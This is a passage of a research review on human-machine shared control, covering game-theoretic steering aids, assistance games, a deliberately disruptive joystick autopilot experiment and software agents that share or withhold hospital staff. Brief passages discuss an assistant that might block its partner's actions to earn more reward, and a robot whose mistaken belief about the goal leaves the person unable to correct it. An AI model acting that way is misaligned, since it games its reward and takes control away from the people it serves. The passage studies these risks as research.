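Blending assumes that the machine's help doesn't change the operator's command, but an operator who notices the help may push less. Game theory models situations like this, where each side's best action depends on the other's. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can improve its own outcome by changing its action alone. In a Stackelberg model, the leader commits to an action first, taking into account how the follower will respond. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (2020) reviews steering aids based on both models,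 including some in which either the driver or the aid can lead.

The drifting cursor example shows the difference. Suppose the operator can now leave some of the drift uncorrected, and the operator's cost function weighs the leftover drift and the operator's own effort equally. The machine's cost function still gives a weight of 3 to the leftover drift and 2 to the machine's own effort.

| Model | Operator's push | Machine's push | Drift left over |
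| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Operator leads | 0.28 | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| Machine leads | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

The side that leads does less. An operator who knows that the machine will make up most of any shortfall can push less, and so can a machine programmed to rely on the operator. The machine's formula is the same in all three rows, but the operator's push ranges from 0.28 to 0.73. The resulting support therefore depends both on $w$, which sets how much the operator's burden counts, and on what the operator expects of the machine and the machine's program assumes about the operator.

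Because real drivers don't calculate equilibria, *Stackelberg Meta-Learning Based Shared Control for Assistive Driving* (Zhao, 2024) models a driver who picks better actions more often than worse ones but doesn't always find the best. The driver makes decisions only now and then, while the machine plans continuously.

Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026), in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, go further and let the robot estimate how its partner reasons during the task. Before the task starts, they calculate a set of models of possible partners. The simplest acts as if the robot weren't there, and the others respond to a robot designed for a simpler partner. During the task, the robot compares the observed motion with the motion each model predicts, updates the probability of each model, and chooses the best response to the mixture of models,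 weighted by those probabilities.

In the cursor game, an operator who ignores the machine pushes 1.0, and the machine's best reply is 0.6. A machine that assumed the Nash equilibrium would push 0.86, which is more than is optimal under its own cost function. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues warn that a wrong model of the human can make help mistimed or, as here, too strong. In their simulations, responding to the mixture of candidate behaviors gave a lower cost than responding only to the most likely one. The simulations had no human participants, and the method can't identify a behavior that is missing from the set.

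A system can also hand over control by changing cost weights instead of $\alpha$. In *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover*, Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi (2025) model a self-driving car returning the wheel to its driver. They gradually shift the weight on path-following error from the aid's cost function to the driver's, and the steering torques follow from the Nash equilibrium. The best schedule, which gave the aid more weight whenever the car strayed from its path, outperformed both an abrupt handover and a fixed equal split. In a simulated lane change based on one participant, it kept the driver's steering input between −0.9 and 0.9, compared with −2.0 to 1.9 after the abrupt handover.

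Shehmar and colleagues fitted cost weights to the driving of ten people in a simulator, none of whom experienced a handover. The researchers then simulated the takeovers with those weights, so the results describe drivers who respond optimally to the aid.

The aid and the driver may also want different things. Banik and Hovakimyan (2025), in *Flip Co-op*, treat the choice of when to take over as part of the game. When the two sides' goals differ slightly, the paper constructs a single function that captures both sides' incentives, which keeps the problem solvable.

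### A machine that doesn't know the goal

In all these formulas, someone has already told the machine what the target is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) removes that assumption by defining a game, of a type now usually called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot receive the same reward (a cost with the sign reversed). The reward depends on what the human wants, which only the human knows. The robot starts with a range of possibilities and has to learn from what the human does. It has no interests of its own to give up, so under Chiou's definitions the problem is entirely one of coordination, and all the difficulty comes from the robot's incomplete information about what the human wants.

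A shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so neither behavior has to be programmed. In one example, a person makes two items, paperclips or staples in any mix, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.55 and a staple at 0.45, while the robot knows only that the two values add up to 1. A person who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.10. The robot can conclude only that paperclips are worth more than staples, so it makes 90 of them, worth 49.5. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that the person values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.10 on their own items but gains 0.50 on the robot's.

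Until the machine has learned the goal, a positive weight on the operator's burden does not guarantee that it will help. Suppose the pilot wants the cursor to stay put, but the machine's program assumes the pilot wants it to move right at 5 units per second. The machine then minimises $w(d+u-5)^2 + ru^2$. With $w = 3$ it pushes 1.8 to the right, and the pilot has to cancel 3.8, which is more than with the openly opposing machine. Raising $w$ to make the machine more "helpful" increases the burden further, and at $w = 8$ the pilot must cancel 4.4. Small errors do less harm. If the program assumes a speed of 1 instead of 5, the pilot has to cancel 1.4, which is still better than no help.

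The operator also can't always correct such a machine. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) analyse a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and two remain to be placed. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A, but the robot starts out 75% sure of B. If the person places a block at the side, the robot assumes that someone working alone would always do this when building A and would do it half the time when building B. Its probability for A rises only from 25% to 40%, so it puts the last block on top, which completes B. If the person places the first block on top, the robot becomes certain of B and completes it. Whenever the robot begins more than two-thirds sure of B, the person can't prevent it from building B.

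Their solution is a robot that assumes the person chooses moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B would then place the top block, which leaves no doubt about the goal, so the robot takes a block at the side as a signal for A and switches at once. They prove that this works from any starting belief in tasks like this one, where the person loses nothing by signaling, provided the person is close to perfectly rational.

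The weak point is that people may not signal this way. A person who wants shape B might casually start with the side block, which would be fine if they were working alone, but with this robot they get shape A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that their robot responds more to what the person does, whether or not the model is accurate. This gives more control to a person who knows the convention, but it could produce the wrong shape for one who doesn't.

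Experiments with software helpers suggest that a wrong guess does less harm when the helper and the person aren't operating the same control. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to infer a person's goal from their actions in a simulated home and fetch the things they would need. A helper that pursued random goals slowed the task by only 2.2%, presumably because a person can mostly ignore an unwanted plate on the table. The trained helper sped up a simulated person by 19.1%, but by only 10.3% when it kept just its single best guess about the goal. It sped up 12 human participants by 19.7%. In a simpler grid world, some large general-purpose models changed their guesses so often that the helper kept reversing direction and never picked anything up.

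*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled the assistance game up to building houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The team earned a point for every correctly placed block and lost a point for every wrong one. With a standard training method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early placements were wrong. To its partner, such an assistant looks the same as one with $w = 0$, even though it was trained on the partner's own reward.

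Laidlaw and colleagues got much further by training a network to predict the person's goal and next moves, then planning with those predictions. Their assistant built about 27% of each house alongside a simulated person, who needed 158 building actions instead of 200. Human participants also needed significantly fewer actions than when building alone. They rated the assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one.

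Before finding this method, they also tried rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed itself, to make it more active. This helped slightly, but they warn that such a reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from placing blocks so that it could place them instead.

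## Comparing an autopilot that assists with one that disrupts

A cost function predicts how much work a machine leaves to its operator, but not how the operator reacts when the machine pushes the wrong way. *Enhancing a Piloting Task Simulator with Real-time Performance Feedback* (Novstrup, Tynan and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that comes close to testing this reaction directly. The researchers programmed a motorised joystick to act as an autopilot that could either assist the person holding it or disrupt their steering. The US defence research agency DARPA funded the work as part of a study of how the body responds to workload when people work with automation.

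### Why participants missed earlier faults

The researchers started from the US Air Force's version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. Experimenters could already make its automatic modes fail, but participants often couldn't tell when this happened. In the monitoring task, working automation detects a faulty light or dial and corrects it after a short time, while failed automation leaves the fault alone. But every fault clears by itself at the time limit, so either way the participant sees a light change and then change back.

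The tracking task had a similar problem. When the automation works, the cursor wanders within a small circle around the target. When it fails, the cursor drifts as it does in the manual task, and a participant who missed the change might think the task had become harder. Such a failure removes the machine's help but does not hinder the participant.

Novstrup and colleagues wanted to study two states of mind, which they call hypothetical. Automation surprise may arise when a system behaves correctly but unexpectedly. Automation frustration may arise when a system behaves incorrectly and makes the person's task more demanding. A pilot might be surprised if the stick suddenly moves by itself to bring the cursor back, and frustrated if they have to wrestle with a stick that steers away from the target. Both states depend on the pilot realising that the autopilot is responsible, rather than the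 cursor's ordinary drift.

These definitions don't quite cover a machine like the reversed autopilot in this experiment. It simulated a failure, so it behaved incorrectly by the operator's standards, but it did exactly what its programmers intended.

### Two modes in one joystick

The joystick was a Microsoft Sidewinder Force Feedback 2, a commercial game controller with motors that can push the stick along two axes. The participant and the motors both pushed on the stick, and its position steered the cursor.

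The assistive mode switched on when the cursor strayed beyond a set distance from the target, and switched off once the cursor had stayed within range for a set time. While on, it pushed the stick towards a position that would bring the cursor back. The disruptive mode ran during intervals the experimenters had scripted, and it turned off the assistive mode if it was on. It pushed the stick in the direction of the drift, so the cursor left the target faster unless the participant resisted.

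Both modes used the same control loop, which ran ten times a second and had up to three steps:

1. The program calculated a target position for the stick. In the assistive mode, this position cancelled the drift and steered the cursor to the centre. In the disruptive mode, it pointed the same way as the drift.
2. The program compared the target position with the stick's actual position, and the difference determined the main push.
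3. In the disruptive mode only, the program added a sideways push that swung back and forth. This shook the stick violently while it still steered, on average, with the drift.

An invented example shows how differently the two modes can feel. The stick's position runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). The cursor is to the right of the target and drifting further right, and holding the stick at −0.3 would just stop it. The assistive mode's stick target might be −0.5, and the disruptive mode's 0.3. A pilot already steering sensibly, with the stick at −0.4, is 0.1 away from the assistive stick target and 0.7 away from the disruptive one. If the push is proportional to the gap, the disruptive mode pushes seven times as hard. As the pilot moves the stick further left, toward −0.5, the assistive push fades and the disruptive push grows.

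### Segments, difficulty and shocks

Participants did the tracking, monitoring and radio tasks at the same time. Each trial had seven 50-second segments, each followed by a 15-second pause in which participants rated the difficulty on five levels from "very low" to "very high". They spoke the rating aloud as part of a fixed radio-style phrase and pressed a matching button. This method was much quicker than the NASA-TLX, and it gave the researchers speech recordings to check for signs of workload.

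After each segment, the program calculated a score from 0 to 100. The score was the percentage of time the cursor had stayed near the target, minus a fixed amount for each mistake or missed response on the other two tasks. If the score was at least 92, the cursor became harder to control in the next segment. The next trial began at the hardest level at which the participant had scored at least 96. Difficulty never fell within a block of five trials, but it returned to the easiest level at the start of the next block. The aim was to keep each participant near the limit of their ability as they improved with practice. Performance did fall over the segments and trials as the task became harder.

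Sounds marked correct and incorrect responses, and 200 milliseconds after an error sound the participant could receive a tenth-of-a-second electric shock to the forearm, with at most one shock in each 20-second interval. The researchers had set the voltage for each person at a level that the person called unpleasant but not painful. They had found in earlier studies that participants worried more about their performance when errors could lead to shocks, and they hoped the shocks would make bodily reactions in the simulator more like those in real work.

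All eleven participants finished the study. Five asked for a stronger shock at some point and two for a weaker one, which may reflect the kind of person who volunteers for such a study.

### What happened when the autopilot turned disruptive

The researchers measured muscles' electrical activity with sensors on the skin. When the autopilot switched from assistive to disruptive, activity in a forearm muscle that helps extend the wrist rose by 5 microvolts on average. About half of the participants also showed a smaller but significant rise in a shoulder muscle. Activity rose significantly in at least half of the participants at several places on the face and neck, including the muscles that move the eyebrows and lips.

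The forearm result mainly confirms that participants fought the stick. The facial result is more interesting because the muscle involved, which draws the eyebrows together, plays no part in steering. Other studies associate activity in this muscle with stress and negative emotion, so Novstrup and colleagues consider the result consistent with surprise or frustration. They add that muscle activity isn't unequivocal evidence of a change in someone's mental or emotional state.

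The facial activity has several other possible explanations. People often grimace during physical effort, and the disruptive mode made the participants work harder and shook the stick. Disruption also made it easier to lose the cursor, which could set off the buzzer and a shock, so some of the activity may have been a reaction to the punishment. The frown muscle also responds to mental workload in general.

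The published analysis compares the periods immediately before and after the disruption began. Before it began, the assistive mode was either pushing the stick or inactive until the cursor strayed, depending on how well the participant was steering. The baseline therefore mixed periods with and without help, in proportions that differed between participants. Some of the rise in muscle activity may have come from losing assistance, and some from a reaction to the sudden change. A stick that suddenly began to shake while steering in the right direction might have produced a similar reaction.

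Comparing the two autopilots doesn't separate surprise from frustration either. By the researchers' definitions, separating them would require an autopilot that behaves correctly but unexpectedly. The assistive mode may already have done this, since it took hold of the stick without being asked whenever the cursor strayed. Comparing muscle activity before and after it switched on could show whether help also startles people.

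Each participant's difficulty ratings correlated with the tracking difficulty, which supports the ratings as a measure of difficulty. However, the paper doesn't compare ratings with and without disruption. The experiment therefore shows that people's bodies react to a disruptive autopilot, but not how much more mentally demanding the task became or whether the assistive mode made it easier.

### Frustration with a robot partner

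Experimenters seem rarely to call two versions of a computer aid "cooperative" and "uncooperative". More often, they probably build a machine that responds slowly or makes mistakes, and describe it by the emotion it is supposed to cause. *Frustrating the user on purpose* (Scheirer, Fernandez and colleagues, 2002) is an early example. In the study, 36 people played a computer game through a deliberately slow interface while the researchers recorded their behaviour and bodily signals, as a step towards computers that can detect a user's emotions.

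In *The Role of Frustration in Human–Robot Interaction*, Weidemann and Rußwinkel (2021) had thirty people hand coloured balls to a robot, which was supposed to drop each ball into the right basket. The participants also had to work out which words and gestures the robot responded to. Each person worked with two robots in turn, the humanlike Pepper and an industrial arm called Panda. A hidden experimenter operated both, but the errors were programmed in advance. Sometimes the gripper stayed open or closed when it should have taken the ball, and sometimes it took the ball and dropped it.

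The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. In the frustration group, each robot made errors in 9 of 11 trials, compared with 2 of 11 in the other group. Participants in the frustration group rated their frustration about 32 points higher on the NASA-TLX's 100-point scale for both the first and second robots. On a scale from 1 to 6, they also rated their control of the situation about 1 point lower after the first robot and 1.5 points lower after the second. More people preferred Pepper, but the two robots didn't differ significantly in how much frustration they caused.

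Smiling and laughing were common reactions to the errors, especially in the frustration group. A system designed to treat smiles as approval would have misclassified these reactions. The difference between the groups is hard to interpret because the researchers recorded only whether each reaction occurred during a session, not how often. Someone who sees errors in nine trials has more chances to laugh than someone who sees them in two.

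The type of error also affected how participants responded. When the gripper stayed open or closed, they more often tried to correct the robot, for example by offering a ball of another colour. When the robot took the ball and then dropped it, they only reacted, for instance with a facial expression. Weidemann and Rußwinkel conclude that people are more willing to help a machine that makes mistakes if they can understand what went wrong.

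As far as participants could tell, the two groups differed in how reliable the robot was. The program was withholding support, since the robot could have taken the ball, but nothing suggested to participants that this was deliberate. The results therefore describe frustration with a partner that seems clumsy, and people might react differently to one that seems unwilling. The study also had no neutral condition, and the task hardly allowed one, because participants could not put the balls in the baskets themselves.

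### Measuring help and hindrance from neutral

A better comparison would include a neutral condition, in which the participant does the same task with the joystick's motors off. The helping effect would be the workload in the neutral condition minus the workload in the cooperative condition. The hindering effect would be the workload in the uncooperative condition minus the workload in the neutral condition.

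In a hypothetical study, participants give the cooperative autopilot an average NASA-TLX score of 42 and the uncooperative one 71. The 29-point gap could mean very different things depending on the neutral score.

| Neutral score | Helping effect | Hindering effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 8 | 21 |
| 68 | 26 | 3 |
| 38 | −4 | 33 |

In the first row, the cooperative autopilot helps a little, and the uncooperative one harms much more than the other helps. In the second, nearly all of the gap comes from the cooperative autopilot's help, and the uncooperative one is hardly worse than having no autopilot. In the third, both autopilots make the work harder, but the cooperative one is still much better than the uncooperative one. An experiment without a neutral condition would show the same 29-point gap in all three cases.

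The third row is plausible. According to *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), a study of people using both hands to control a robot remotely, an active assistant can cause temporary mental friction if operators don't notice when control shifts between them and the machine. It can also make opposing muscles tense against each other until the operator adapts. Experimenters should therefore let participants practise with the assistive autopilot before measuring its effect, or the result will partly reflect how unfamiliar it is. Participants should get the same practice with the disruptive mode, since they may also learn to handle a stick that works against them.

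### Keeping the autopilots comparable

The two autopilots should carry out their programs equally reliably. For example, each might handle 20 radio calls and do nothing on 2 of them because of a simulated fault, so the cooperative autopilot helps the pilot on 18 calls and the uncooperative one opposes the pilot on 18. Any difference in results between them then can't be due to one breaking down more often, an explanation that Weidemann and Rußwinkel's design doesn't rule out.

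The two modes should also act for similar lengths of time and at similar moments. In the joystick experiment, the participant's own steering triggered the assistance, while a script triggered the disruption. A clumsy participant could therefore get a lot of help and a skilled one almost none, although both met the same disruptions. Because the assistive mode switches on only when the cursor has strayed, the assisted periods are those in which the participant was doing badly. Comparing them with the unassisted periods could make the help look harmful. One remedy is a yoked control, in which one participant receives the machine's actions at the times recorded for another.

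Adaptive difficulty causes a further problem when an experimenter compares autopilots. Suppose a participant scores 90 without help and 94 with it. Under the 92-point rule, the help makes the next segment harder, which raises the workload and hides part of the benefit. If a disruptive autopilot instead lowers a participant's score from 94 to 80, the next segment does not become harder, which hides part of the harm. An experimenter could still use the rule to find the right level for each person during practice with the motors off, then keep the difficulty constant for the real comparison.

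Shocks also differ between the conditions, because the autopilot that causes more errors causes more shocks. An experimenter could leave the shocks out, or give every participant the same number at the same times regardless of errors. But shocks on a fixed schedule would no longer be feedback on performance, which was part of their purpose.

### Checking that participants noticed

If participants don't notice what the autopilot is doing, a finding of no difference is weak evidence of how people respond to an uncooperative machine. After each session, the experimenter can ask whether the autopilot did anything, when, and whether it helped. It's best to ask an open question first, because "Did you notice the autopilot working against you?" gives the answer away. The check matters most when the autopilot withholds support, because participants may not be able to tell this from the neutral condition.

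Some participants may notice that the task became harder and blame the drift. Their workload ratings can still measure how much harder the task became, but their frustration ratings shouldn't count as frustration with the machine. The experimenter should decide before the study how to treat these participants, because dropping them after seeing the results makes it easy to find the expected effect.

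Novstrup and colleagues shook the stick so hard that nobody could miss it, but this added physical work. A light showing when the autopilot is steering would make it noticeable without adding force. It would also show participants in the cooperative condition when they were getting help, which the assistive mode's gentle push might not do.

### Separating physical from mental effort

The NASA-TLX has separate scales for mental and physical demand, but people don't necessarily keep the two apart when they answer. *Flow in human-robot collaboration* reports a study in which people assembled products with a robot that worked at a slow, fast or adaptive pace. On a 20-point scale, the average rating of physical demand was 4.59 with the slow robot and 6.84 with the fast one. Mental demand also rose, from 4.81 to 6.35, although the experimenters had expected the pace to affect mainly time pressure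 and physical demand. The ratings don't show whether the faster pace required more thought or whether a tiring task simply feels more demanding in every way. Frustration, however, was 5.35 with both the slow and the fast robot, and fell to 4.27 with the adaptive one.

Besides ratings, the experimenter could use sensors in the stick to record how hard the participant pushes, which is fairly direct evidence of physical work. The other tasks in the battery can help measure mental work. If participants miss more radio calls or respond more slowly to warning lights while the autopilot opposes them, the struggle is probably taking up attention as well as strength. Slower responses to the lights could also have a physical cause, because it is harder to answer a light with a hand that is holding a shaking stick. Letting participants answer aloud or press a button with the other hand would reduce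 that problem.

A fourth condition could isolate the effect of the shaking by having the stick shake as violently as in the disruptive mode without pushing the cursor away from the target. With invented scores of 50 for the neutral condition, 62 for shaking alone and 71 for the full disruptive mode, the shaking would account for 12 of the 21 points of the hindering effect and the push away from the target for the other 9. This assumes that the two effects add up, but a participant might cope well with either one alone and be overwhelmed by both together.

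Even those 9 points would include some muscle work, because resisting a push takes force. To remove that work, the experimenter could have the autopilot move the on-screen cursor instead of the stick. The participant would still have to steer against the autopilot, but without the stick pushing against their hand. We would learn more about opposition in general, but less about a stick in a real cockpit, where crews have sometimes had to pull against the autopilot with both arms.

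### Balancing the order

Hart's caution about the order of sessions applies here, and practice adds to the problem. Suppose the true workload scores are 50 for neutral, 42 for cooperative and 71 for uncooperative, and practice lowers a participant's score by 5 points with each session. If everyone takes the conditions in that order, the measured scores are 50, 37 and 61. The helping effect appears to be 13 instead of 8, and the hindering effect 11 instead of 21, so the experimenter would wrongly conclude that help matters more than hindrance.

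Three conditions have six possible orders. If equal numbers of participants follow each order, every condition comes first, second and third equally often, and practice lowers each average score by the same 5 points. The scores are then 45, 37 and 66, and both effects are correct.

Balancing the order of sessions doesn't remove the irritation that a bad autopilot leaves behind. If an uncooperative session adds 6 points to the next session, the neutral and cooperative averages each rise by 2 points, because each of those sessions follows the uncooperative one in two of the six orders. The uncooperative session can't follow itself, so its average stays the same. The helping effect is still 8 points, but the hindering effect shrinks from 21 to 19. Stronger lasting irritation would make the harm look even smaller. A break between sessions or a visit on another day would reduce the irritation.

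Giving each participant only one condition, as Weidemann and Rußwinkel did with their two groups, avoids the problem. But it makes estimates less precise, because differences between people are mixed in with differences between conditions. Their 32-point difference in frustration after the first robot had a 95% confidence interval from about 15 to 50 points. A study of that size could easily miss a helping effect of 8 points.

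## Comparing an agent that shares resources with one that holds them back

Unlike the joystick autopilot, many machines have work of their own, and an operator who wants their help may have to give something up in return. Chiou, who defines cooperation as giving something up for a shared goal, tested this with a software agent that could lend its staff to the participant or keep them. Chiou and John Lee, who supervised the dissertation, published the first part of the work as *Cooperation in Human-Agent Systems to Support Resilience* (2016), and the second part appeared as *Negotiated and reciprocal exchange structures in human-agent cooperation* (Chiou, Lee and Su, 2019).

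### Two hospitals that are busy at different times

The experiments used a microworld in which the participant assigned patients and staff to rooms in one hospital while the agent ran a neighbouring one. Each hospital had six rooms and began with three nurses, two doctors and two surgeons. Every patient needed a nurse and either a doctor or a surgeon, so a hospital could use only half of its rooms at once unless its neighbour lent it more nurses. Treatment took 60 seconds. The waiting room held six patients, and the hospital turned away any others.

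Each trial lasted eight minutes, divided into five 96-second intervals. Two patients arrived in a slow interval, five in a medium one and eight in a fast one. Three nurses could treat at most 4.8 patients per interval, so a hospital without borrowed staff had nurses to spare in a slow interval, could almost keep up in a medium one, and fell behind in a fast one. The agent's fast intervals always coincided with the participant's slow ones, and vice versa, so the quieter side could lend staff with little effect on its own patients.

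Chiou told participants to treat as many patients as possible. If they asked whether this included working with the agent, Chiou said they could decide how to reach the goal. After each trial, a bar chart showed the total for both hospitals. Everyone received a flat 10 dollars, so nobody earned more by hoarding nurses.

### The rules behind the two agents

The high-cooperation and low-cooperation agents followed the same kind of rule, with different numbers and different checks.

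| | High-cooperation agent | Low-cooperation agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of sharing with 1–2 patients waiting | 100% | 50% |
| Chance of sharing with 3–4 patients waiting | 75% | 25% |
| Chance of sharing with 5–6 patients waiting | 50% | 0% |
| Part 1: when it asks for staff | When it needs them and the participant has them available | Whenever it needs them |
| Part 2: what it gives when the participant has run out of some type of staff | That type, if it has one free | Any free member of staff, at random |

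If the participant asks for a nurse when the agent's hospital has four patients waiting and one free nurse, the high-cooperation agent agrees three times out of four and the low-cooperation agent once in four. With six patients waiting, the low-cooperation agent always refuses.

The low-cooperation agent still shares resources, so the experiments compare more support with less. Chiou points out that a competitive agent, by contrast, might have requested all the staff and refused to return any. The experiments include no neutral condition in which participants worked without a neighbour.

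### Negotiated exchange

In Part 1, staff changed hospitals only when one side asked and the other agreed, which Chiou calls negotiated exchange. A request from the agent covered the participant's control panel until the participant answered it. Two experiments used this arrangement, with 36 people in each. Every participant played two trials with each agent, and half met the high-cooperation agent first.

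In Experiment 1, the participant's quiet period came before the busy one. To measure willingness to share, Chiou counted only requests for staff that the other side had.

| | High-cooperation agent | Low-cooperation agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants accepted, of the agent's valid requests | 35.8% | 23% |
| Agent accepted, of the participants' valid requests | 54% | 28% |

Participants were less generous than either agent, but they shared more with the high-cooperation agent. They did not exploit it by asking for more staff and refusing to give any back. They made more requests to the low-cooperation agent. Chiou takes this as a sign that they were still willing to engage with it, though a refusal also gives people a reason to ask again.

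The two hospitals together treated more patients with the more cooperative agent (p = 0.01). The difference was small, partly because staff left unused by one hospital often worked in the other. The low-cooperation agent treated more patients in its own hospital, which made up for some of those the participant failed to treat.

In Experiment 2, 36 new participants had the busy period first. They should have asked for staff early, since the agent's hospital was quiet, but their requests peaked towards the end of the busy period, rather than halfway through it as in Experiment 1. These late requests left a queue of patients, and participants were still using the staff they had when the agent's own rush began. The low-cooperation agent then sent them an especially large number of requests.

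Chiou attributes this to cognitive tunnelling, the narrowing of attention under sudden high demand. Participants concentrated on their own rooms and neglected the button that would have brought help. They may also have lacked an example to follow, because the agent made few requests, whereas in Experiment 1 it had asked for staff from early on. Participants' own scores accounted for 66% of the variation in the joint score in Experiment 2, compared with 11% in Experiment 1, which Chiou reads as another sign that they were working more on their own.

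The rush affected how often participants asked for help, but they still agreed to the agent's requests for staff about as readily as before. They agreed more readily with the high-cooperation agent than with the low-cooperation one. Joint scores were again lower with the low-cooperation agent (p < 0.01), especially among people who had met it first. This suggests that overloaded operators may fail to ask for help even when a machine would give it, so a machine that waits for a request may withhold support when operators need it most, even if it was not programmed to.

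### Reciprocal exchange

Chiou responded by using reciprocal exchange, in which each side can give staff whenever it likes and the other can neither request nor refuse them. Sociologists had found that people trust each other more when they exchange favours this way than when they bargain, because giving without a guaranteed return shows good faith. Chiou expected this to increase sharing overall and widen the gap between the two agents.

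Part 2 had 50 participants, 25 with each agent, and each played two trials with the busy period first. Sharing increased, and the average joint score was 35.97 patients, compared with 32.61 in the matching trials of Part 1. Some of this gain may not be due to the form of exchange, because Chiou had also redesigned the interface and cut the agent's delay when assigning staff from eight seconds to four. Chiou concedes that the change in structure can't explain all of the gain.

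The scores also give little evidence that sharing worked better than working separately. Chiou calculated that a fast and lucky player who never shared could treat 21 patients and the agent 16, for a total of 37. Real participants were slower than that ideal player, so their average of 36 doesn't show that sharing failed either. A neutral condition would have shown whether sharing helped.

Contrary to expectation, joint scores were practically the same with both agents (p = 0.81), and the two agents gave away similar numbers of staff. They differed in what staff they gave and when. Participants immediately used more of the staff they received from the high-cooperation agent (p = 0.03).

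Two more participants gave the agent no staff, and Chiou replaced them because their data would have skewed the analysis. One explained, "I was going so fast I forgot the other agent". Both had understood the task and scored fairly high on a questionnaire about trusting others, though their behaviour alone would have made them seem uncooperative.

### Why returning more staff did not help

Chiou measures reciprocity as the percentage by which the staff a participant gave exceeded the staff the participant received:

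$$\text{reciprocity} = \frac{\text{given} - \text{received}}{\text{received}}$$

Someone who receives 10 nurses and gives away 8 has a reciprocity score of −20%, while someone who receives 4 and gives away 5 has a score of +25%, although the second exchange moved half as many nurses. The measure therefore makes it easier to score high when a partner gives little. In Experiment 1, reciprocity averaged −19% with the high-cooperation agent and +10% with the low-cooperation agent. In Experiment 2, it was about the same with both agents, at 36% and 38%.

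In Part 2, where the agents gave similar amounts, participants gave back about 5–6% more than they received to the high-cooperation agent and 13–18% more to the low-cooperation agent. The extra generosity did not raise the joint score. Chiou traced this to busy participants often putting a patient in a room with only some of the staff needed, such as a nurse but no doctor. This emptied the list of spare nurses, which triggered both agents to give. The high-cooperation agent would then send a nurse if it had one free, while the low-cooperation agent sent whoever was free. A participant who needed a doctor and got a surgeon had to click the message away and often sent the surgeon straight back.

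Each returned surgeon counted as reciprocity, but participants returned them during their own rush, when they should have been keeping staff. The same people gave the low-cooperation agent less later, when it was under pressure. Chiou suggests that some of them may have been using gifts to signal what they needed, since they had no other way to communicate. One participant called it "a burden needing to deal with someone else when you can't communicate with them."

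### Collegiality and usefulness

Chiou concludes that researchers have paid too much attention to automation's reliability and too little to its collegiality. Collegiality here means how a machine behaves as a peer with a common goal, including the intentions its actions signal and the intentions people perceive. Chiou argues that collegiality may matter more than reliability when a person and a machine work side by side and neither supervises the other.

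The experiments support part of this. Both agents ran their programs without faults, but in Part 1 they led their partners to behave differently and produced different joint scores.

The difference is harder to attribute to the agents' willingness to share, because the low-cooperation agent was also less useful in other ways. In Part 1 it asked for staff that the participant didn't have, and each of these requests blocked the control panel. An agent that shared as freely as the more cooperative one but made the same careless requests might also have lowered the joint score. In Part 2 both agents gave similar amounts, so nearly the only difference left was that one chose carefully what to give and the other chose at random.

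A cleaner experiment would need four agents, combining a high or low sharing rate with careful or careless requests. If participants responded differently to agents that made equally careful requests but shared at different rates, the effect would come from the amount of support. Even then, participants might be reacting to having fewer nurses, not to the agent's apparent attitude. Someone with one spare nurse has more reason to refuse a request than someone with three, whoever is asking. Chiou acknowledges that the experiments can't separate a social response from one that the task produces.

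Because the agents refused requests at random, the low-cooperation agent, which granted about a quarter of them, may have seemed unreliable to participants rather than uncooperative. In interviews after Part 2, about 13 of the 50 participants mentioned how capable the agent was. One had held staff back even when the agent's hospital was overloaded, for fear that the agent "would not use them correctly."

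Participants also failed to notice much of the high-cooperation agent's good behaviour. It showed consideration partly by not interrupting them with requests, which people rarely give credit for. One of its partners described it as thinking much as they did, although it was more careful than most participants about what it gave. Designers who want operators to respond to a machine's consideration may have to make it visible, though this would make the machine more intrusive.

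### The machine penalty

Chiou told participants that their neighbour was an automated agent, and no one worked with a human neighbour. Other researchers have compared the two in simpler games, usually the prisoner's dilemma, and often found that people cooperate less with a machine than with a person in the same situation, a gap called the machine penalty. It seems to occur outside the laboratory too, since drivers are more likely to deny the right of way to a self-driving car than to another human driver.

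In a 2021 study by Karpus and colleagues, participants expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human, but they cooperated less with the AI and felt less guilty about exploiting it. The researchers call this "algorithm exploitation". *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that it appears in some countries but not in others.

de Melo and Terada (2019), in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, isolated the effect of the label. They had 945 people in the United States and Japan play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and told some that the partner was a person and others that it was a machine. Everyone actually played the same script, which defected in the first round and then copied the participant's previous move. The partner also had a face on the screen, either American or Japanese in appearance.

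When the face was from the other culture, participants cooperated in 41% of rounds with a supposed human and 34% with a supposed machine. The gap disappeared when the face was from the participant's own culture, or when a foreign face showed cooperative emotions, such as joy after both had cooperated and regret after exploiting the participant. Since the partner followed the same script throughout, the 7-point gap came from what people believed about it. The same-culture face and the cooperative emotions also worked by changing beliefs, which should make designers a little uneasy, because a smiling face can lead people to cooperate with a machine whose behavior doesn't warrant it.

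*Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) focuses on the machine's behaviour instead. The paper's program, S#, starts with a set of strategies computed from the rules of the game. It continually updates its estimate of the score it can achieve, sets aside strategies that fall short of that score or conflict with its partner's latest proposal, and follows one of the rest for a few rounds. It can also send messages from a fixed list, such as proposals, praise and threats, that match the strategy it is following.

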